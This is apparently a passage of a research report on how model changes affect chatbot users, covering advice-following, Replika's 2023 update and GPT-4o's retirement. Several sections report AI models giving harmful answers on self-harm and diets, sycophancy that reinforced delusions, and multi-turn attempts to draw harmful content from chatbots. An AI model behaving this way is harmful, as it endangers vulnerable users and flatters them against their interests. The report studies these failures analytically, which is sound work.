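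The share of people who followed GPT-4o's advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had their questionnaire answers. People who described their problem as very severe followed the advice least often, but 62% of them still did. Following the advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

These findings all rely on what people remembered and chose to report. The experiment also can't show how often people follow bad advice, because an automated filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. Everyone talked to the same version of GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether people follow a newer model's advice more.

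The persuasion experiments can't fill that gap, because changing people's opinions is different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared five models under three kinds of conversation. The combinations that shifted opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to act, and the two effects were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to act, for example by signing a petition.

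People may also become more willing to take advice simply by using a chatbot more. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, participants' survey answers for another, and neither for a third. In all three groups, people felt slightly closer to the chatbot each day and became slightly more willing to act on its suggestions. Memory did not speed up either change.

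At the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. That is a lot of trust after five days, but they had agreed to take relationship advice from a chatbot, so they may have been more willing to trust one than most people are. If the habit of asking builds this trust, users may initially trust a new model as much as they trusted its predecessor, whether or not its advice is as good.

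### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on harmful prompts

OpenAI's published tests left open whether ChatGPT became less safe when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. An outside group published a direct comparison that October. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, gives the results:

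| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, out of 120 | 52 (43%) | 63 (53%) |
| Responses that encouraged the user to continue | 9% | 99% |

GPT-5 gave harmful responses to some prompts that GPT-4o had refused. GPT-5 often added a warning, but put it right beside the dangerous information.

Quinn's report gives only the total number of harmful responses for each model, which isn't enough to tell whether the difference of 11 is statistically significant. If the two models received the same prompts, GPT-5 had at least 11 newly failing cases, but significance depends on how many results changed in each direction. If 15 got worse and 4 got better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If 30 got worse and 19 got better, it would occur about 15% of the time.

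Chance can't explain the jump from 9% to 99%, but it's less clear what the jump means. GPT-5 may have tended to end all kinds of replies with an offer to do more. Counting these offers mixes good replies with bad ones, because offering a meal plan to someone who asked for a dangerous diet makes things worse, while inviting someone who mentioned suicide to keep talking might be the right response.

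Landymore reported for the news site Futurism that OpenAI objected to the test because CCDH had used the API, which outside developers use to access the models, instead of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said the results did not reflect improvements it had made in early October.

The second objection has some merit, since OpenAI estimates that the October 3 update greatly improved replies to people in distress. But people who used ChatGPT in August and September had the earlier version. CCDH's comparison is some of the only public evidence on whether the switch from GPT-4o made things worse for them, and it suggests that the switch did.

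The first objection is harder to assess. ChatGPT has safeguards that the API lacks, so CCDH probably found more harmful responses than a ChatGPT user would have seen. This difference wouldn't explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o if CCDH accessed both models the same way. But ChatGPT's safeguards could have narrowed or closed that gap in the app.

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) show how hard it is to measure the effect of an app's safeguards. They tried over several messages to persuade each chatbot to produce harmful content, and succeeded 62% of the time with ChatGPT's API and 38% of the time in the app. However, the app mostly served GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5, while the API served GPT-5.3-chat, so the app's lower rate may have come from the model instead of the safeguards. Google's Gemini did no better in the app, where they succeeded 67% of the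 time, than through the API, where they succeeded 62% of the time.

### Why GPT-5 answered more

CCDH blamed a change in training. OpenAI had trained earlier models mainly to decide whether to refuse a request, but it trained GPT-5 for "safe completion", giving the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules. If a teenager asks how little she can eat, a model trained the old way might refuse. One trained for safe completion might explain the dangers of eating too little and suggest someone to talk to, but it might also misjudge what the rules allow and give her a number.

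According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH considered this method less effective than refusals at preventing unsafe output. OpenAI reports that the method made models both safer and more helpful. But OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, another reasoning model, while CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, so both could be right about the models they tested.

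In either case, GPT-5's greater capability may not be the cause, because a company can make a model of any size refuse more or less often. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, did worse than its predecessor on self-harm after OpenAI set out to make it less preachy.

Over a longer period, newer models have mostly done better, as Transluce found for delusions and mania. But Steel and colleagues found no improvement in a newer release of Gemini.

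### Better at noticing a crisis, worse at holding back

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, found that newer OpenAI models had become safer in one respect and less safe in another. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, each with ten fixed user messages. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

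| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in the other two measures were. The averages also don't show the lowest scores within conversations. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini did worse, scoring 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

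Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-4o as consistently sending people to their doctor when they asked about stopping medication. A successor like GPT-5-mini would be more likely to notice if the sertraline user were in danger, but also more likely to give her a direct answer about the tablets.

These results need more support before anyone relies on them. The first author's company built the automated judge, and nobody has yet independently checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The empathy scores were all close to the top of the scale, so any difference would be hard to detect. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 model that became ChatGPT's default, so the two may have different faults.

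### Agreement with the user

The evidence on agreement is thinner and shows no steady trend. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), GPT-4o's advice beat GPT-5's on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-5.2 also gave way to users' stored beliefs less often than GPT-4o did. But Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 corrected course in flattering conversations more often than the larger Opus 4.5, a difference Anthropic attributed to training.

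### What must be true for existing users

None of the studies cited here took established users of one model and moved some of them to another. Most participants in the persuasion and advice experiments had no history with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research and note that their results may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Akbulut and colleagues followed people for five days, but they compared kinds of personalization rather than an old model and its successor.

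*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied people with real histories. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. But it observed people who had chosen how to use the app and did not assign them to a model.

To apply any of the comparisons between models to existing users, one has to assume that the difference between the models is the same with a history as without one:

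> new model with history − old model with history = new model without history − old model without history

The memory experiments give good reason to doubt this. Some models became much more sycophantic when given a profile of the user, while others hardly changed. A new model could even be safer for new users but less safe for existing ones.

Each kind of evidence needs further assumptions:

| Evidence | What must also be true |
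|---|---|
| Persuasion experiments | A model that argues about politics on instruction is a good guide to one that answers personal questions without such instructions |
| Advice-following study | People follow harmful advice about as often as safe advice, and follow a new model about as often as GPT-4o |
| CCDH's harmful prompts | ChatGPT's safeguards leave the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o roughly as it was in the API |
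| Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations | Clinicians would agree with the automated judge, and GPT-5-mini behaves like the model the user gets |

User trust is the hardest factor to predict. A user who has had two years of good answers may believe the new model's first bad one, especially if it arrives in the same app under the same name. That would make a regression more harmful than the experiments with strangers suggest. But if the new model sounds different, she might check its answers more carefully for a while, which would make the regression less harmful than they suggest.

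## When users lose a model they are attached to

A model change can hurt someone even if every reply from the new model is safe. Suppose the sertraline user had talked to GPT-4o most nights since she opened her account, and had given it a name. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, she would have lost something she relied on. She might then have slept badly, stopped telling anyone about her mood, or looked for a less careful chatbot.

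The safer behavior itself can hurt a user. If the new model no longer says it loves her, or no longer agrees that her sister is against her, she may feel rejected, even though the model may be following better rules.

### When a companion no longer seems the same

Perceived identity discontinuity is a user's sense that a companion is no longer the same one, even though the app and its name haven't changed. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person after an illness such as dementia. In that research, changes in morality or personality mattered more than memory loss. A model change usually preserves a chatbot's memories but alters its personality, so keeping a user's saved notes may do little to preserve the companion the user knew.

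De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika, an app that offers AI companions as friends or romantic partners. In a survey of 101 users, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing their Replika, a pet, a favorite brand or other things. Asked how much they would mourn each loss on a 100-point scale, they gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favorite brand 47. They expected losing their favorite app to be about as disappointing as losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more.

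The researchers recruited both groups from online communities of Replika fans, so these were probably some of the app's most devoted users.

### Replika's 2023 update

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role play for subscribers everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On March 24 the company let people who had joined before February 1 go back to their original companion.

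De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Reddit's Replika communities from January and February 2023:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
| Posts with terms linked to mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

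The refund posts are a sign that users valued the product less. The researchers found no comparable shift at the same time in 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the time of year and the usual complaints about updates don't explain the shift. But people posted four times as often after the change, and some may have been newcomers who came only to complain.

Counting words also exaggerates distress. When the researchers read 100 posts that software had labeled as sad, 65 explicitly mentioned sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. In a similar check of 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's struggles, though nearly all of those writers blamed the change in Replika.

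### Imagined updates

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. The researchers randomly chose whether the companion stayed the same or turned cold and rejecting, and whether the company offered a way back to the original. Average mourning scores, out of 100, were as follows:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
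| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the old version reduced mourning after the cold update, but only by about a quarter. It also nearly doubled mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A company that offers the old version after every minor update might worry some users needlessly.

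An experiment with 302 other participants is closer to an ordinary model change because the imagined updates were improvements. Mourning averaged 13.9 when nothing changed and 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40.0 when the companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. Better language skills alone raised participants' sense of identity discontinuity from 18 to 46 but mourning by less than 8 points, so people can notice that a companion has changed without grieving much.

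Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that the kind of update affects how people expect to feel. They are weaker evidence about what happens after a real update, because people often misjudge how badly and for how long a loss will upset them.

### Replika and ChatGPT compared

The research later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* with an added analysis of ChatGPT. Boles (2026) reported the results that September in *Chatbot attachment issues*, an article for Harvard's news site. De Freitas and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both Replika's 2023 update and the launch of GPT-5.

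| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The larger rise for Replika makes sense for an app built around intimate relationships. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's users had no warning, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the kind of relationship.

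The size of the rise also depends on the method. Based on the daily counts in the 2024 version of the research, the share of Replika posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%, roughly half the increase in the journal version. De Freitas told Boles that the study captures markers in language rather than clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are not typical of the population.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

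ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which leaves ChatGPT |
| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o as an option for paying users |
| September 2 | OpenAI announces that it will send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user picked |
| September 27 | Nick Turley confirms that ChatGPT may switch models mid-conversation when a topic is sensitive or emotional |
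| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| February 13 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

Free users, including the sertraline user in the example, never got GPT-4o back. It had been the default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original ChatGPT model (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o for its company lost it for part of a conversation under the September routing, often when they were most upset. OpenAI did this deliberately because it considered its reasoning models better at handling distress. The switch may have protected some people and made others feel abandoned just when they had opened up. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how often either happened.

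Explaining GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved in those respects and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That small share could still be a lot of people. If half of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users opened it on a given day, 0.1% would be 400,000 people. The figure also seems to be a share of all users, most of whom couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. A count of daily users also doesn't measure how much each of them would miss the model.

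AIChief's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and legacy ChatGPT models*, citing OpenAI's support pages, reported that existing conversations would continue with GPT-5.2. A user could open a chat with a companion of two years and find all the old messages, but the next reply would come from a different model.

OpenAI made the loss harder in ways unrelated to safety. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" on X and said he hoped it would die soon. Wu describes how such remarks became part of the dispute.

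### What the #Keep4o posts say

Users who wanted the model back posted on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from August 6–14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fit none of the study's categories.

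One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is a clear example of identity discontinuity, because for that user no other model could be Rui, however well it imitated him. Others grieved that they had no chance to say goodbye. A creative professional, by contrast, called the sudden removal a huge blow to business.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private complaints into a protest. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The coercive posts were no more likely to use the language of grief. The 52% is a rough estimate because the group is so small, but it suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, which a company can fix without keeping an unsafe model.

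Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to the model, and 21% opposed routing and other changes to how the model behaved.

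Neither study can show how common these views were among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each, so a few very active people may strongly influence the percentages. People who were happy with the new model had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and has so far compared its labels with a human's only for users' reasons, on a sample of 200.

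### Distress and harm

Reported distress is what people say they feel. Measured harm would be a change in something like a depression score, hospital visits or time spent with friends, compared with similar people who kept the old model. All the evidence on GPT-4o's removal described here is of the first kind:

| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Replika users' surveys and the imagined updates | How people expect to feel |
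| Reddit posts before and after updates | The words that people choose to post |
| #Keep4o posts | Why people protested and what they wanted |

The distress users express after losing a model may not match how much the loss harms them. Someone may grieve for a month after losing a chatbot that had encouraged her to avoid her friends, yet be better off a few months later. Another user may post nothing about the loss but stop sleeping and end up in hospital. People may also exaggerate their distress in public posts because they are writing for an audience.

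Even so, dismissing the posts would be a mistake. Hundreds of people described the same kind of loss on two very different products, and some mentioned suicide. Clinicians would take a patient who said those things seriously without waiting for a controlled trial. The posts are good evidence that a few users need help when a model disappears, but they can't show how many do or whether keeping the model would have been better for them.

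The complaint that newer models are cold is also hard to measure. Keeman and Keeman designed their study partly to test it and found no significant difference in empathy, but their scripted conversations involved no shared history. A user who misses an older model may find no comfort in a new model's replies, even if they are just as empathetic.

### The retirement of GPT-5.6

OpenAI has continued to retire models. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4.5 and o3. In November, when OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's regular chat, it announced that it would retire the GPT-5.6 models on December 23, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026).

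Some users called the news "painful", as Blake reported, and thought GPT-6.2 was worse. GPT-5.6 had been ChatGPT's default only since August. If people are mourning it, then they can become attached to a model in less than the 15 months that GPT-4o was the default. But they may be complaining about a worse replacement rather than grieving for a companion, and nobody has yet sorted these reactions the way Lai and Wu sorted the posts about GPT-4o.

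### Whether to take the old model away

The case for retiring GPT-4o is that it harmed vulnerable people. In Transluce's tests it often reinforced delusions or mania, and its warmth may have contributed, because training for warmth can increase sycophancy. The people who miss GPT-4o most may therefore include those it was harming. Their wish to keep it is poor evidence that it was good for them, just as users' approval of the sycophantic April 2025 update was poor evidence that the update was safe. Keeman and Keeman mention one researcher's view that the attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal.

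But the strength of this argument depends on how safe the replacement is. In August 2025 the replacement was a version of GPT-5 that did badly on OpenAI's own mental health test and worse than GPT-4o in CCDH's comparison. By February 2026 most people had moved to GPT-5.2, which did much better on OpenAI's later tests. OpenAI therefore had a stronger safety case for the second removal than for the first.

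The main argument for continued access is that adults should be able to decide whom or what they talk to. Many used GPT-4o for work or harmless company. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes some evidence that companion chatbots briefly reduce loneliness and improve mood, along with reports of dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. Taking the model from everyone to protect a minority also removes those benefits.

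The users who most need protection are often the least able to judge which model is safe for them. A man in a manic episode would happily choose the model that agrees with him. Keeping the old model available also tends only to postpone the loss. Subscribers who got GPT-4o back in August lost it again six months later, after more time to grow attached. A company could let only users without warning signs keep the old model, but then it would be taking the model away from the most distressed users, and it would have to either tell them why or hide the reason.

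A gradual transition is meant to spare users a sudden loss without keeping the old model forever. Whether it helps depends on how much harm the old model does in the meantime. Suppose 100,000 people are attached to a model that seriously harms 0.3% of them each month, while its replacement would harm 0.1%. Suppose also that switching immediately would harm 1% of them, but switching after three months' notice would harm 0.4%. The notice would prevent 600 cases of harm from the switch, but three more months of the old model would add 600, so the delay would have no net benefit.

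| | Harm from the models over three months | Harm from the switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch immediately | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Switch after three months | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |

With these invented numbers, the two plans come out even. If the old model harmed 0.5% of these users a month, waiting would harm 600 more people. If it harmed 0.2%, waiting would harm 300 fewer. Nobody has published estimates of any of the four rates, so anyone who argues confidently for either plan is guessing. A reasonable rule is to move quickly when a model is clearly dangerous and slowly when it is only a little worse.

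The dilemma would be less severe if a company could make a model both warm and safe. A model may be able to show warmth to someone in a crisis without agreeing with everything they say. Keeman and Keeman's results give some hope, since the newer models recognized crises better without becoming less empathetic, though they did worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

### Making the change easier

*"Death" of a Chatbot (2026)* reports that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users' relationships with chatbots. Companies have mostly relied on a few general measures:

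| Measure | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the change | Gives people time to finish work, save chats and say goodbye | Leaves them with the old model's faults for longer |
| Access to the old model | Reduced mourning in the imagined cold update | Does the same, and may deepen the attachment |
| Tone settings | Bring back some of the warmth | Can't make a different model feel like the old one to everyone |
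| Export of chats or memories | Preserves a record, and may let people rebuild the companion elsewhere | Carries the old model's bad advice along with the rest |

OpenAI has been giving users more notice before it retires a model. It removed GPT-4o in August 2025 on the day its successor launched, but gave that model's users 15 days' warning in 2026. Jin reported the end of GPT-5.5 at least 27 days ahead, and GPT-5.6's users have had about a month. Subscribers could also try GPT-6 from early October, more than two months before GPT-5.6's planned retirement, so they could compare the two. That overlap is probably more useful than notice alone, because people can move one project or one kind of conversation at a time.

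With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI added base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These would suit someone who misses a cheerful manner, but not the user who said that Rui could exist only in GPT-4o. The new settings also need their own safety tests. If a warm setting makes the model agree with users more, the company may restore part of the behavior it meant to remove, and many of the people who were attached to the old model will choose that setting.

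A user who exports two years of GPT-4o's replies and pastes them into another chatbot gives the new model a long record of warmth and agreement, which it may continue. Exported notes can also make some models more sycophantic. Despite these risks, Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry part of a relationship across models, because users who can't take anything with them when they leave can only protest.

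Moving to the API doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to Wu, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, on February 17, 2026, and the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. People who went to the API to find their companion got an earlier GPT-4o without ChatGPT's safeguards.

Researchers also disagree about what a good ending should do. De Freitas and colleagues tested a way back to the original companion, though their experiment measured only what people expected to feel. *"Death" of a Chatbot* takes the opposite approach. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, the paper proposes that the chatbot acknowledge the user's feelings but help them move toward other activities and people, instead of repeatedly trying to revive an earlier version. The paper also recommends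 gradual "sunset modes" and a review of the psychological impact before major updates. It draws mainly on English-language Reddit posts, and its designs remain proposals.

A careful company might let most users return to the old model for a short time and give more active help to people who show signs of crisis. It could also announce the model's retirement plainly and without jokes, which would not reduce safety.

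### Rules on changing or ending a service

Since July 15, 2026, China has regulated AI services that imitate a person's character and interact with users emotionally. The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require providers to give notice before taking human-like features offline. Providers would also have to watch for emotional dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when someone threatens suicide.

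On the day the rules took effect, users lost companions they had made. Italy's order to Replika in 2023 had a similar result. In both cases the authorities wanted to protect people, but the companies responded by cutting off relationships that some of those people depended on. A regulator could reduce this risk by stopping new sign-ups immediately while setting a transition period for existing users and requiring help for those in distress. A transition period would be harder to justify for children, or for a companion that encourages self-harm.

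A duty to announce that a feature is going offline may not cover an ordinary model change. When OpenAI replaces a default model, ChatGPT stays online under the same name, so a user can lose a companion even though no feature was removed.

The European Union's Digital Content Directive of 2019 fits that situation better, because it covers changes to a digital service as well as its end. If a change leaves consumers more than slightly worse off, they can generally cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. The directive predates ChatGPT, and it's unclear whether a model that is safer but colder would count as worse. Cancelling also wouldn't bring the companion back, and only about 1% of the #Keep4o posts that made a demand asked for compensation.
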